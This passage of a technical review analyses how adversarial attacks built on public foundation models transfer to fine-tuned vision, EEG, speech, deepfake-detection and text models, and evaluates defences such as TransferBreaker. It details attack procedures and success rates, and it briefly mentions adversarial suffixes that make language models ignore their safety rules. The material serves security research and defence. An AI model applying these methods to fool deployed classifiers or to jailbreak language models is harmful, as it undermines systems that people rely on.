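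The linear-probed child lost more balanced accuracy in all 18 matched comparisons. By success rate, it was more vulnerable in 17, and the difference in the other was tiny (34.54% against 35.29%). Linear-probed children lost about 22.6 points at a budget of 0.05, while fully fine-tuned ones lost only about 20.8 points even at a budget of 0.2.

The protection from full fine-tuning depended on the parent model. On imagined movement, with training and test recordings from the same person, full fine-tuning cut the attack success rate from 97.20% to 14.34% for children of the encoder CBraMod, but only from 96.30% to 91.29% for children of LaBraM.

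### What the parent's weights are worth to an attacker

Arakelyan and colleagues also attacked the fine-tuned models without any surrogate, using only the foundation model's features. *Headless Horseman* (2020) had shown that an attack on a feature extractor, with no access to the head, could lower a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by over 40%. Arakelyan et al.'s backbone attack was more effective than almost all the attacks transferred between fine-tuned models, and nearly as effective as white-box attacks. On average, it changed the fine-tuned models' output probabilities more than white-box attacks did.

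The study also reports that the backbone attack was far stronger than a black-box attack that relies on querying the target. That comparison is weak because the black-box attack could make only 10 queries per image. Such methods usually need 1,000 to 100,000, according to the paper.

The paper claims that access to the parent's weights helps an attacker as much as all other knowledge of the target. The evidence comes from a test with one parent, a ResNet-50 pretrained with SwAV. The researchers trained two sets of children with recipes that differed only in batch size, then used one set as targets and the other as surrogates. The surrogates represent an attacker who knows the target's dataset, training mode and head but not its final weights. On average, the backbone attack did at least as well as these surrogates on all four datasets.

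However, both attackers in this test have the parent's weights, since the surrogates are fine-tuned from the same public ResNet-50. The test doesn't include an attacker who knows the recipe but not the parent, and who would have to start from other weights. The two attacks also maximise different losses, one based on labels and the other on features. The test supports only the narrower claim that an attacker who already has the parent gains little by copying the developer's recipe.

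Even the narrower claim may not hold outside image classification. In the EEG experiments, a feature attack that used no knowledge of the task reduced balanced accuracy by an average of 5.93 points. An attack using class prototypes from 20 labelled examples per class reduced it by 22.90 points on the same children, nearly four times as much. For imagined movement in people absent from the training data, the average loss rose from 20.06 points with 20 examples per class to 30.31 with 100. The average loss was still 16.70 points when Cong and colleagues took the examples, 74 per class, from one person in a different laboratory's dataset.

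### LoRA and adapters compared with full fine-tuning

Linear probing, LoRA and adapters all keep the parent's weights fixed, but LoRA and adapters change what the encoder computes. *Downstream Transfer Attack* compared these two methods with full fine-tuning on three parents, all vision Transformers of the same size. AugReg was trained to classify labelled images, DINO to give similar features to altered copies of an image, and MAE to fill in hidden patches. The adapters were AdaptFormers, which run small extra layers alongside the existing ones. Each method produced ten children from each parent, one per dataset.

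The attack in the study first selects which layers to disturb. A vision Transformer of this size turns an image into 197 tokens, each a vector of 768 numbers, and every layer outputs a new version of them. For a given layer, the attack computes the cosine similarity between each token of the clean image and the same token of the perturbed image, then averages over the tokens. A low average means the perturbation has changed the layer's output a lot.

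The attack first takes three steps against only the first layer. If the average similarity there falls below 0.25, it stops. Otherwise it attacks all the layers from about a third of the way up at once and picks the four whose similarity ends lowest. It then restarts from a random point inside the budget and takes 20 steps against those four.

The most vulnerable layers were 1 to 3 for MAE, 7 to 9 for DINO, and 11 and 12 for AugReg. An attacker can identify these layers from the parent alone. For fully fine-tuned CIFAR-10 children, lower similarity on the parent also went with a higher success rate on the child, whichever layer the attack targeted.

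The table gives success rates for this attack and for Ban and Dong's universal perturbation, averaged over the ten datasets at a budget of 10/255. Any error on the test set counts as a success, including errors the child model also makes on unperturbed inputs.

| Attack | Parent | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New attack, adapted to each image | AugReg | 96.44% | 95.78% | 95.15% |
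| | MAE | 94.77% | 95.57% | 94.90% |
| | DINO | 88.13% | 94.32% | 95.90% |
| | Average | 93.11% | 95.22% | 95.32% |
| Ban and Dong's universal attack | AugReg | 34.39% | 45.63% | 47.83% |
| | MAE | 94.74% | 95.39% | 95.01% |
| | DINO | 23.02% | 48.65% | 56.65% |
| | Average | 50.72% | 63.22% | 66.50% |

*Downstream Transfer Attack* concludes that parameter-efficient methods leave a child more vulnerable than full fine-tuning does. But for the new attack, nearly nine-tenths of the gap in success rate between full fine-tuning and LoRA comes from two of the 30 pairs of children, both with DINO as the parent. On SVHN (house numbers), the success rate was 37.09% after full fine-tuning and 78.00% after LoRA, and on CIFAR-10 it was 74.82% and 90.31%. Ordinary mistakes don't explain the gap, because the error rate on clean images averaged 14.2% for both methods.

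The new attack succeeds so often that it leaves little room for differences between fine-tuning methods. The universal attack is weaker on two of the parents, and its success rate there differs much more between methods. The largest gap is again for DINO and house numbers, where it succeeded 5.38% of the time after full fine-tuning and 87.40% after LoRA. The new attack's success rate also differs between methods when the parent is harder to attack. With a parent trained on adversarial examples, it succeeded less than 30% of the time on fully fine-tuned children, and almost 10 points more often on LoRA children with similar clean accuracy.

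At layer 8, the features of children tuned with LoRA or AdaptFormer stayed more similar to the parent's than those of fully fine-tuned children. This agrees with the language-model results on forgetting, in which LoRA generally changed behaviour less than full fine-tuning, even where it changed the structure of the weights more. Parent and child also agreed more closely on perturbed images than on clean ones, which suggests that fine-tuning leaves the distortion caused by the attack largely intact.

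Full fine-tuning blocked most of an attack in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, but very little here. The new attack chooses its layers more carefully, but NRDM, an older attack that always disturbed layer 8, still had an average success rate of 82.49% on fully fine-tuned children. The perturbation budget therefore looks like the more important difference, since the earlier study kept the overall distortion much smaller. The studies also used different fine-tuning data, so the budget may not be the whole explanation.

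### Exceptions to the rule about freezing

Freezing more of the parent doesn't always increase transfer. With AugReg as the parent, the new attack worked slightly better on fully fine-tuned children than on the others. The largest difference was on house numbers, at 89.88% after full fine-tuning, 81.62% after LoRA and 76.88% after AdaptFormer. This is surprising because the attack works best on AugReg's last layers, which fine-tuning usually changes most. The study reports only one result per child, so the differences may be partly due to chance.

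A clearer exception is MIRepNet, a fourth encoder that the EEG study tested but left out of its overall averages. Its developers had pretrained it only on imagined movement, the same task its fine-tuned versions perform.

| Test | Child | Clean balanced accuracy | Under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New person | Linear probing | 49.69% | 5.63% |
| New person | Full fine-tuning | 58.33% | 9.72% |
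| Same person | Linear probing | 56.94% | 9.42% |
| Same person | Full fine-tuning | 70.49% | 10.57% |

The fully fine-tuned models lost more points of accuracy, mainly because they started with higher accuracy. All four models ended far below the 25% expected from random guessing, so full fine-tuning provided hardly any protection. Cong and colleagues suggest that specialised pretraining leaves more of the task's structure in the encoder. If the encoder already separates the classes well, there is little need for full fine-tuning to change the directions that the attack exploits.

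The new head causes a different kind of exception. A frozen encoder helps an attacker only if the attack targets something the child keeps from the parent, and the new head replaces the parent's labels. *Defeating Misclassification Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (2019) ran three standard attacks on parent classifiers and tested the resulting inputs on children with new tasks. Most success rates fell from almost 100% to about 2%. Two of the three attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, search for the smallest change that crosses one of the parent's class boundaries. The child's boundaries are elsewhere, so such a change often won't cross any of them.

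*With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) explains why an attack on features avoids this problem. It describes a child by the number of layers $K$ that its developer froze. Each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so if a perturbed picture of a cat produces exactly the same output at layer $K$ as a picture of a dog, the child must give both pictures the same label, whatever its private layers compute. In practice, a small perturbation can't achieve a perfect match, and how much the remaining difference matters depends on the private layers. The best layer to attack therefore depends on $K$. For a child with everything frozen except its head, the 2019 study identifies the last frozen layer as the best one to attack.

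The way developers choose $K$ makes it hard to study freezing in models that are already in use. Wang and colleagues explain that developers tend to freeze nearly all layers when the new task is very similar to the old one, and to retrain all of them when it is very different and they have plenty of data. If a survey of deployed children found that frozen ones were easier to attack, part of the reason could be that their tasks are closer to the parent's.

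A deeper head could in principle hinder transfer by adding computation that the attacker can't see, but there is little evidence that it does. Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, exploited the simplicity of a linear head by building images that make one feature of the frozen encoder very large and keep the others near zero. If two classes give that feature weights of 0.3 and 0.2, a feature value of 1,000 produces scores of 300 and 200, and the fine-tuned model assigns nearly all its probability to the first class. The attack weakened slightly when they added layers to the head. However, it starts from a blank image, so it isn't a small perturbation of a real input.

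Three-layer heads gave no noticeable protection in the experiments by Arakelyan and colleagues. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) found that adding hidden layers on top of a frozen, robust encoder improved accuracy under a white-box attack with projected gradient descent. With a different attack loss, robustness stayed about the same. The deeper head may have made the gradient harder to follow without making the fine-tuned model much safer. An attack on the parent model's features doesn't need a gradient through the head, so a deeper head wouldn't stop it in this way.

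### How many weights change, and where

The number of trained weights predicts transfer poorly. A three-layer head has more trained weights than a one-layer head, but all of these weights come after the encoder. The attacks by Arakelyan and colleagues worked about equally well on both. LoRA trains far fewer weights than full fine-tuning and usually allows more transfer, but with MAE as the parent model, the difference was under one point for both attacks in the table.

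Two models can share most of their weights and still not be vulnerable to the same perturbations. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compared versions of LLaVA that combine the same language model with different vision encoders. The language model usually has many times more parameters than the encoder, but perturbed images transferred well only between versions with related encoders, such as two based on CLIP. The shared language model made little difference, presumably because it receives the image only after the encoder has processed it. Transfer therefore depends on whether the layers that first process the input are still the parent's.

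Longer training is another way to make an update larger. Nafez and colleagues found that extending the fine-tuning of speech recognisers from 30 to 1,000 hours of recordings lowered the error rate under attack by only 4 to 5 points.

A small update can block transfer, depending on what it changes. *Snare* (2026) built adversarial suffixes, strings of text that make a language model ignore its safety rules, on three families of models. The suffixes' success rate fell to zero on versions of the same models with a LoRA module. The module appears to be part of the paper's proposed defence, so the result doesn't show how ordinary LoRA fine-tuning would affect transfer.

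None of these experiments isolates the effect of how much the encoder changes. The existing comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning simultaneously vary the number of trained weights, their position in the model and the usual learning rate. A researcher could isolate the effect by fine-tuning one foundation model with LoRA at several ranks and learning rates, measuring how far the features moved each time, and testing the same perturbations on every fine-tuned version.

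### The size of the model

No study seems to have varied only a model's size while keeping the pretraining data, fine-tuning recipe and attack fixed. *Downstream Transfer Attack* comes closest, with an experiment that fully fine-tuned small, base and large AugReg parents (roughly 22, 86 and 300 million parameters) on four datasets. The attacker always used a parent of the same size as the child.

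The results for the base model are unreliable because, for two of the three attacks, they don't match the paper's main results for what should be the same children. The figures for Ban and Dong's attack are identical to those for DINO children elsewhere in the paper, so someone probably copied the wrong row. The table gives the average success rates reported in the paper's size experiment, with a separate column for the averages calculated from its main results.

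| Attack | Small | Base, as listed | Base, from main results | Large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New attack | 93.07% | 88.25% | 95.15% | 75.25% |
| NRDM | 74.41% | 91.15% | 91.15% | 58.23% |
| Ban and Dong's attack | 16.78% | 20.66% | 35.28% | 4.75% |

The large fine-tuned models were the hardest to attack, whichever set of figures for the base-size models is right. At least for the new attack, whether the small or the base-size models were the easiest depends on which set is right.

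Depth might explain this pattern better than the number of parameters. The small and base versions both have 12 blocks and differ mainly in width, while the large version has 24. If fine-tuning rotates the gradient a little in each block and the rotations add up, as in the earlier example, twice as many blocks would rotate it further. But the attacks also change with model size. NRDM targets layer 16 in the large model and layer 8 in the others, and the new attack targets four layers at every size, which is a smaller share of the large model. An attack tuned mostly on base models could also work less well on large ones.

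Two comparisons of convolutional networks gave conflicting results on whether the fine-tuned versions of a deeper network are easier to attack. Arakelyan and colleagues tested ResNet-50 and the deeper ResNet-101, both pretrained on ImageNet with SimCLR. On three of the four datasets, attacks succeeded more often on average against the fine-tuned versions of ResNet-101, for example 55.09% against 51.57% on CIFAR-10. On Flowers, they succeeded less often against ResNet-101's versions, at 28.54% against 30.26%. Ban and Dong had tested the same two architectures with the later SimCLRv2 pretraining and found that the fine-tuned versions of ResNet-101 made fewer errors under attack on average.

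The success rates in the first of these comparisons call for some caution because they include mistakes the models would make without an attack. In the same table, the rates for families pretrained to colour black-and-white pictures are about 89% on CIFAR-10 and 98% to 99% on CIFAR-100. Random guessing among 10 or 100 classes would give error rates of 90% or 99%. The fine-tuned models in those families may therefore have been poor classifiers before any attack, and differences in clean accuracy could also partly explain gaps of three or four percentage points between other families.

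Larger models tend to do slightly better in white-box tests, as in the ImageNet experiments by Zhang and colleagues, but the parent's training can easily matter more than its size. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2023) fine-tuned models on adversarial examples to make them robust, and found that a smaller parent with robust pretraining gave better results than the larger CLIP, which had none.

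## Controlled comparisons of training data and pretraining

Perturbations often transfer best between models with related encoders. BGSNet and CPGNet, which detect changes between satellite images, use the same type of encoder. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026), perturbations built on either system worked better on the other than on most unrelated systems. The shared encoder type may be the reason, but the two systems could also be similar in other ways. A researcher has to vary each similarity separately to find out which one matters.

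*Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) sorts transfer attacks into eight cases by whether attacker and defender match in dataset source, architecture and class balance. Pretraining isn't one of these factors, but Mamede and colleagues include it in their study of deepfake detectors, the largest controlled comparison of pretraining and training data so far.

### Sixty detectors and two attacks

A deepfake detector classifies a picture of a face as authentic or manipulated. Mamede and colleagues combined six network architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets to make 60 detectors. Three of the architectures are convolutional networks and three are Transformers. The pretraining task was either ImageNet classification or face recognition. Four of the training sets contain one type of manipulation each (swapped, reenacted, fully synthetic or edited faces), and the fifth combines all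 four. The authentic images are the same in every set. Fine-tuning updated all the weights.

The researchers then used two attacks to perturb 2,000 manipulated images against each detector, with a budget of 8/255, so that the images would pass as authentic.

The version of AutoAttack in this study combines a form of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size, a search for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and a random search that needs no gradients.

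The other attack, CW-EOT, combines the Carlini-Wagner attack with random transformations. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{T}\left[\max\{m_s(T(x+\delta))+1,\ 0\}\right]$$

where $m_s$ is the surrogate's score for "manipulated", shifted so that zero is its decision threshold, and $T$ is a random transformation. Each of the 100 steps averages over ten copies of the image, which the attack slightly rotates, shifts, rescales and covers with noise. The perturbation therefore has to survive small changes to the image. It also has to push the score a full unit past the threshold, not just across it.

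Both attacks almost always fooled the detector the researchers built them on (average white-box success rates were 99.78% and 99.96%), so their failures on other detectors are failures to transfer.

### Comparing like with like

Comparing the average success rate of pairs with the same architecture to that of all other pairs can give a misleading estimate of the effect of architecture, because leaving out the white-box pairs unbalances even a design as tidy as this one. Of the 540 remaining pairs with the same architecture, 60 (11%) also share training data, compared with 600 (20%) of the 3,000 pairs with different architectures. If sharing training data raised the success rate by 20 points and sharing an architecture did nothing, sharing an architecture would appear to lower the success rate by about 1.8 points.

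Mamede and colleagues instead compare pairs that agree on everything else. For example, they take all surrogates with ImageNet pretraining that learned from swapped faces, and all targets with ImageNet pretraining that learned from edited faces. These form 36 ordered pairs, of which 6 have the same architecture and 30 don't. The difference between the two average success rates estimates the effect of architecture within this group. The matched contrast is the average of such differences:

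$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H}\left(\overline{\mathrm{ASR}}_h^{\,\text{same}} - \overline{\mathrm{ASR}}_h^{\,\text{different}}\right)$$

Here $\overline{\mathrm{ASR}}$ is an average attack success rate, and $H$ contains every group with at least one pair of each kind. There are 90 such groups for architecture.

The table gives the contrasts in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. "Architecture family" means convolutional network or Transformer, and that row excludes pairs with exactly the same architecture. The training data row excludes detectors trained on all four manipulations.

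| What surrogate and target share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact architecture | 22.34 (18.88 to 25.80) | 13.48 (9.71 to 17.25) |
| Pretraining | 9.39 (7.58 to 11.20) | 21.25 (16.42 to 26.09) |
| Training data | 3.19 (1.68 to 4.70) | 19.03 (14.60 to 23.46) |
| Architecture family | 3.73 (1.70 to 5.77) | 7.12 (4.35 to 9.88) |

All eight contrasts are positive and remain statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The direction of transfer had no statistically significant effect at the group level. For instance, transfer from Transformers to convolutional networks did not differ reliably from transfer the other way.

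### The leading factor depends on the attack

Architecture matters far more than any other factor under AutoAttack, but pretraining and training data both matter more than architecture under CW-EOT. An outsider ranking surrogates by how well they match a private model would therefore need a different ranking for each attack.

Some of the change arises because CW-EOT transfers better overall. Its average success rate is 19.52%, compared with 7.21% for AutoAttack, which leaves more room for large differences in percentage points. This is clearest for pretraining. Under AutoAttack, pairs with matching pretraining averaged 12% and other pairs 2% or 3%, a ratio of about five. Under CW-EOT, matching pairs averaged 27% or 33% and other pairs 6% or 12%, a ratio of about three. So pretraining isn't obviously more important under CW-EOT, although its contrast in points more than doubles. The contrasts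 for architecture and training data change in relative terms as well as in points. Divided by each attack's average success rate, the contrast for architecture falls from about 3.1 to 0.7, and the one for training data rises from 0.4 to 1.0.

Mamede and colleagues suggest that detectors with the same architecture have similar decision boundaries close to an image, that detectors trained on the same data rely on similar features, and that each attack exploits one of these similarities more than the other. This is plausible, but they did not measure gradients or features.

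Part of the effect of training data under CW-EOT could have a duller explanation. The attack's loss is zero, and so is its gradient, once the surrogate scores an image as authentic by more than one unit under all the transformations. If a surrogate that learned only from swapped faces already misses an edited face by that much, the attack has no reason to perturb the image at all. A target that learned from edited faces will still catch it, and the pair's success rate falls. The paper doesn't report how many images this affected. It could be a lot, because most of the detectors were specialists. Those that learned from one manipulation had an average AUC of 93.1% on that manipulation, whereas the average for all 60 detectors on mixed manipulations was 75.3%. (AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random manipulated image a higher score than a random authentic one, so 50% is guessing.)

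Overlap in training data does not fully explain transfer either. Under CW-EOT, transfer between detectors trained on all four manipulations and those trained on swapped, reenacted or synthetic faces averaged 24% to 34%. For detectors trained on edited faces, the average was only 13% to 14%, even though the combined training set also includes edited faces.

### Few of the pairs share a parent

In this study, a parent is one architecture with one set of pretrained weights. There are 12 parents with five children each, so only 240 of the 3,540 ordered pairs of children are siblings. This limits what readers can learn about inherited weaknesses from each comparison.

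The contrast for training data contains no siblings. The researchers trained each combination of parent and training data only once, so any two detectors with the same training data have different parents. The 19.03 points therefore come entirely from pairs that differ in architecture, pretraining or both.

The contrast for pretraining averages 870 groups. In 750 of them, the surrogate and target have different architectures, so the two detectors can't have started from the same weights. They share the data and task of their pretraining, and some settings that differed between the two kinds of pretraining, such as how the researchers normalised the input. Most of this contrast therefore does not measure inheritance from a common parent. Only the other 120 groups compare siblings with pairs whose pretraining differs.

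Of the 90 groups, 40 compare siblings with pairs that have different architectures. The other 50 involve detectors with the same architecture but different pretraining.

Mamede and colleagues don't give a separate average for siblings, but their group averages imply that it was between 27% and 69% under AutoAttack. Pairs with the same architecture averaged between 21% and 32%, depending on the architecture, while pairs with different pretraining averaged only 2% or 3%. The lower bound assumes that every success among the pairs with different pretraining occurred between detectors with the same architecture. Siblings were therefore much easier targets than the average pair (7.21%), but the range is too wide to say by how much. All the siblings were fully fine-tuned, and the study did not test any child against perturbations from its untuned parent.

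The confidence intervals come from removing one detector at a time and recalculating the contrast. They show that no single detector drives the results, and the main pattern also held after removing any one architecture or training set. The intervals don't measure how much a contrast would change if the researchers trained the same 60 detectors again from different random seeds. The study covers only deepfake detection.

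### The best surrogate for each image

An average over surrogates describes an attacker who picks one without knowing which is suitable. Mamede and colleagues also calculated the success rate for the best possible choice. In the stricter version, the attacker can't use a surrogate with the target's architecture, or one whose training data includes all of the target's. For each image, they took the perturbation that lowered the target's score most, from any remaining surrogate and either attack. The average success rate was then 64.48%, compared with 7.21% and 19.52% for the averages over surrogates.

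This is an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve by choosing among these perturbations, because the choice uses the target's own scores. An image also counts as a success if any of its perturbed versions works. For a target that learned from one manipulation, 30 surrogates remain, so two attacks give 60 versions of each image. If each version independently worked on a random 1.7% of images, at least one would work on about 64% of them. The real success rates are higher and the successes overlap, but the example shows how individually weak perturbations can produce a high bound.

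An attacker could get close to the bound by submitting many versions of an image and seeing which ones pass, but not with a single attempt. The restrictions exclude all siblings but still allow surrogates with the same pretraining as the target, so the figure doesn't apply to an attacker who knows nothing about the target. With every other detector allowed, including siblings, the best choice succeeds on 96.37% of images.

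### Pretraining on the same data without sharing weights

Further evidence suggests that two models can share weaknesses from pretraining even if they did not start from the same weights. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo et al., 2020) compared networks pretrained on ImageNet with networks trained from random weights. Their tasks were to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, several conditions in chest X-rays, and the spread of breast cancer in slides of lymph node tissue. The networks used the Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 architectures, and the perturbation budget was about 2.5/255.

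The table gives the AUC before and after the attack. An AUC of 0 after the attack means that every diseased image got a lower score than every healthy one.

| Images | Architectures | Both networks pretrained | Both from random weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retina | same | 0.94 to 0.00 | 0.86 to 0.44 |
| Retina | different | 0.94 to 0.24 | 0.86 to 0.55 |
| Chest X-ray | same | 0.78 to 0.31 | 0.75 to 0.48 |
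| Chest X-ray | different | 0.78 to 0.50 | 0.75 to 0.64 |
| Tissue | same | 0.87 to 0.61 | 0.87 to 0.41 |
| Tissue | different | 0.87 to 0.75 | 0.87 to 0.71 |

For retinas and X-rays, pretraining made attacks transfer much better, even between different architectures. In the rows with the same architecture, the pretrained networks were fine-tuned from the same model and on the same images, which is close to the best case for an attacker. It also helped the attacker to know that the target was pretrained. When the target was pretrained but a surrogate of the same architecture wasn't, the AUC on retinas fell only to 0.80.

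On tissue slides, the effect reversed. Bortsova and colleagues point out that pretraining improved clean performance most on retinal images, less on X-rays and not at all on tissue slides. They suggest that a network keeps more of what it learned from ImageNet, including the weaknesses, when that knowledge is useful. Three applications are too few to establish this, but a second experiment gives it some support. Its target networks were trained on a tenth of the data, which left less data to move them away from their starting weights. On tissue slides, attacks between pretrained networks then worked slightly better than attacks between networks trained from random weights, although both were weak (performance fell from 0.79 to 0.73 for the pretrained networks and from 0.81 to 0.78 for the others).

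### Different examples of the same kind

Attacks can transfer less well when the surrogate and target learn from different examples, even if those examples come from the same dataset. Bortsova and colleagues randomly split the patients in each application into two halves and trained surrogate and target networks with the same architecture from random weights. When both networks learned from the same half, the attack reduced the AUC to 0.44 on retinas, 0.48 on X-rays and 0.41 on tissue. When they learned from different halves, it reduced the AUC only to 0.56, 0.56 and 0.67.

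The kind of image and the task stayed the same, so a good part of the apparent effect of "different data" can come from using different samples. In the deepfake study, changing the training set changes both the manipulated images and the type of manipulation, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

Sharing a pretrained model can partly make up for differences in training data. In the experiment with small training sets, the surrogate and target had no patients in common, but when both were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, the attack still reduced the AUC on retinal images from 0.88 to 0.13. The attack had almost no effect between networks trained from random weights (0.61 to 0.60).

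The amount of fine-tuning data seems to matter less, at least for the speech recognisers that Nafez and colleagues tested. After fine-tuning on 1,000 hours of data, the recognisers' word error rate was still about 82% under an attack made using the parent model.

### Changing the distance by degrees

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability*, varied the similarity of two datasets in steps. They measured transfer by comparing how far a transferred perturbation moves the target's output with how far a white-box perturbation of the same size moves it:

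$$\alpha_1 = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\ell\left(f_t(x),\, f_t(x+\delta_s)\right)}{\ell\left(f_t(x),\, f_t(x+\delta_t)\right)}\right]$$

Here $f_t$ is the target, $\ell$ measures the distance between two outputs, and $\delta_s$ and $\delta_t$ are the perturbations built on the surrogate and the target, respectively. This quantity is a measured counterpart of the surviving fraction from the first-order estimate.

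The target was a ResNet-18 trained on pictures of vehicles. The surrogates were five other ResNet-18s, trained on mixtures of animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10. As the similarity to the target's data rose from 0% to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, $\alpha_1$ went from 0.310 to 0.318, 0.338, 0.337 and 0.358, while the surrogates' accuracy after fine-tuning for the vehicle task rose from 45% to 82%. The distance between datasets therefore had a large effect on how well the surrogates could be adapted to the target's task, but only a small effect on the attack. The relationship was very weak for individual images, with a correlation of −0.06 between $\alpha_1$ and the fine-tuned surrogate's loss. These networks also didn't share a pretrained parent model, and the mixtures changed the classes along with the images.

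Liang and colleagues tested sibling text models by fine-tuning the language model BERT on five datasets. They transferred attacks between the IMDB model, which judges whether a film review is positive, and each of the other four. The table gives $\alpha_1$ in both directions.

| Sibling's data | Sibling's task | Sibling to IMDB model | IMDB model to sibling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Movie Review | positive or negative | 0.584 | 0.743 |
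| Yelp | positive or negative | 0.648 | 0.562 |
| AG News | topic of a news article | 0.293 | 0.295 |
| Fake News | whether an article is fake | 0.150 | 0.028 |

The Yelp model was trained on the same task as the film-review models, but with reviews of other things. Its attacks on the IMDB model worked slightly better than those from the other film-review model, though attacks in the opposite direction worked somewhat worse. The large drop came with the two news datasets, which differ in both texts and task. Because there was only one model per dataset, this is only weak evidence that changing the task matters more than changing the inputs.

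*Two Sides of the Same Coin* proposes an attack based on the same idea. When the source model's data differs too much from the child's, the attacker uses a sibling fine-tuned on more similar data as the surrogate.

Zhang and colleagues found that image classifiers fine-tuned from a common parent were more fragile when their data differed more from ImageNet, which is the closest thing to a graded comparison for such models. They measured this difference as the maximum mean discrepancy between the pretrained network's features for ImageNet and its features for each of seven downstream datasets. The discrepancy is large when the two sets of features have different distributions. But the attack was white-box, so the finding doesn't show how well the parent's perturbations transferred. The seven datasets also differ in their classes and in the number and size of their images.

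A more recent comparison adds little, because it did not test transfer and its figures look unreliable. John and Behmanush (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, fine-tuned three ImageNet networks on handwritten digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The most robust network varied with the dataset. Under projected gradient descent with the most damaging budget, MobileNet kept 69.62% accuracy on handwritten digits and ResNet-50 only 31.89%, but on CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 kept 23.20% and MobileNet 14.35%. Random noise lowered DenseNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.37% to at most 50.76% at every budget, including one of only a quarter of a brightness step. Noise that faint should have almost no effect, so a fault in the evaluation probably caused much of the loss.

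### New inputs or new labels

New inputs and new labels could affect transfer in different ways. New labels change the slope of the loss at the output in the formula for the child's gradient, even if the encoder stays the same. Unfamiliar inputs can cause fine-tuning to change the encoder, and the parent's gradient may be less informative on images unlike those the parent was trained on.

The deepfake detectors come closest to isolating the effect of the inputs, since all 60 perform the same task, but none of the pairs used to compare training data were fine-tuned from the same foundation model. The two BERT models for reviews have the same task and parent model as the IMDB model, but there are only two of them. The medical version of SAM changed both the images and the task, as did most of the datasets in the study of 352 image classifiers.

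None of these studies holds the images fixed and changes only the labels used to fully fine-tune a child. A researcher could do this fairly easily with a dataset that already has two sets of labels, such as animal photographs labelled by both species and background. They could fine-tune the same parent once on each set of labels and attack both children with the same perturbations.

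## Defences that try to break transfer

If a perturbation transfers because the parent and child are sensitive to the same directions, training the child to ignore those directions should stop the transfer. A defence can test this explanation more directly than comparing finished models can, because the researcher changes the suspected cause while keeping the parent, data and task the same. The most complete test so far is TransferBreaker, the speech defence by Nafez and colleagues.

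### Speech recognisers under attack from their parents

Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned four public speech recognisers (two versions of Whisper, plus wav2vec 2.0 and MMS) separately on about 30 hours each of Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, which gave 12 children. The children's average word error rate was 16.4% on clean recordings, and perturbations built on the parents raised it to 92.6%. The same perturbations raised the parents' average from 24.5% to 136%, so ordinary fine-tuning weakened the attack, but the children's transcripts were still useless. The paper describes the attack as close to white-box strength but gives no white-box result for an undefended child, so it's unclear what fraction of the white-box damage transferred.

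These high error rates come from different kinds of failure. Whisper predicts each word partly from the words it has already written, so a perturbation can make it repeat itself or produce fluent text unrelated to the recording. It transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a late train as a subtitle credit followed by thanks for watching. The other two models label short slices of sound and mostly break words into misspelt fragments. A reader would notice these fragments but could easily miss Whisper's invented text.

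In a test with Whisper-medium, wav2vec 2.0 and Polish parliamentary speech, the error rate under attack was still about 82% after fine-tuning on 1,000 hours of speech, even though the error rate on clean recordings kept falling. But the fine-tuning made only one pass through the data, and nobody measured how far the features or gradients had moved. Even that much new speech may not create much of a mapping gap, so the result doesn't show that a large gap fails to protect against transfer.

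### Training against the parent

Adversarial fine-tuning adds perturbed examples with correct labels to the child's training data. In the ordinary version, the developer builds each perturbation on the child as it stands at that moment. To first order, training then minimises

$$L_t(x,y) + \varepsilon \,\|\nabla_x L_t(x,y)\|_q$$

where $L_t$ is the child's loss. For a cap on each audio sample, the norm is the sum of the absolute slopes. This shortens the child's gradient whatever its direction. Nafez and colleagues propose building the perturbations on the frozen parent instead, which changes the objective to

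$$L_t(x,y) + \varepsilon \,\nabla_x L_t(x,y) \cdot u_b(x)$$

Here $u_b$ is the direction of the parent's worst perturbation. Only the child's slope along that direction counts, so the child can stay sensitive in other directions. The ordinary method shortens the child's gradient, while training against the parent can also turn it away from the attacker's direction. *PubDef* (2023) similarly aimed to defend against attacks from public models where developers can accept only a minimal loss of clean accuracy.

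The two methods should therefore protect against different attacks, and they do. For Polish and Portuguese, averaged over three of the recognisers, the parent's perturbations gave an error rate of 91.4% without a defence, 37.6% after ordinary adversarial fine-tuning and 23.0% after training against the parent. Under a white-box attack on two of the recognisers, the order reversed, with error rates of 57.6% for the ordinary method and 65.6% for training against the parent. If training on perturbations had only made the children more robust in general, the ordinary method should have given the lower error rate in both tests. This is the best evidence so far that transfer depends on particular directions the child inherits.

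TransferBreaker also penalises movement in feature space:

$$\frac{1}{d}\,\|h_t(x+\delta) - h_b(x)\|_2^2$$

where $h_t$ and $h_b$ are the child's and parent's encoder features and $d$ is the number of entries. The penalty pulls the child's features for a perturbed recording towards the parent's features for the clean one. It therefore discourages both sensitivity to the perturbation and drift away from the parent.

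Discouraging drift improved robustness. For Whisper-medium in Polish, the error rate under attack was 28.4% without the penalty, 26.6% when the penalty used the child's own clean features as its reference, and 24.2% when it used the parent's. A child can apparently become safer while training holds its features close to the parent's, which is a reason not to treat feature similarity as a measure of vulnerability. The paper doesn't report how close the clean features stayed.

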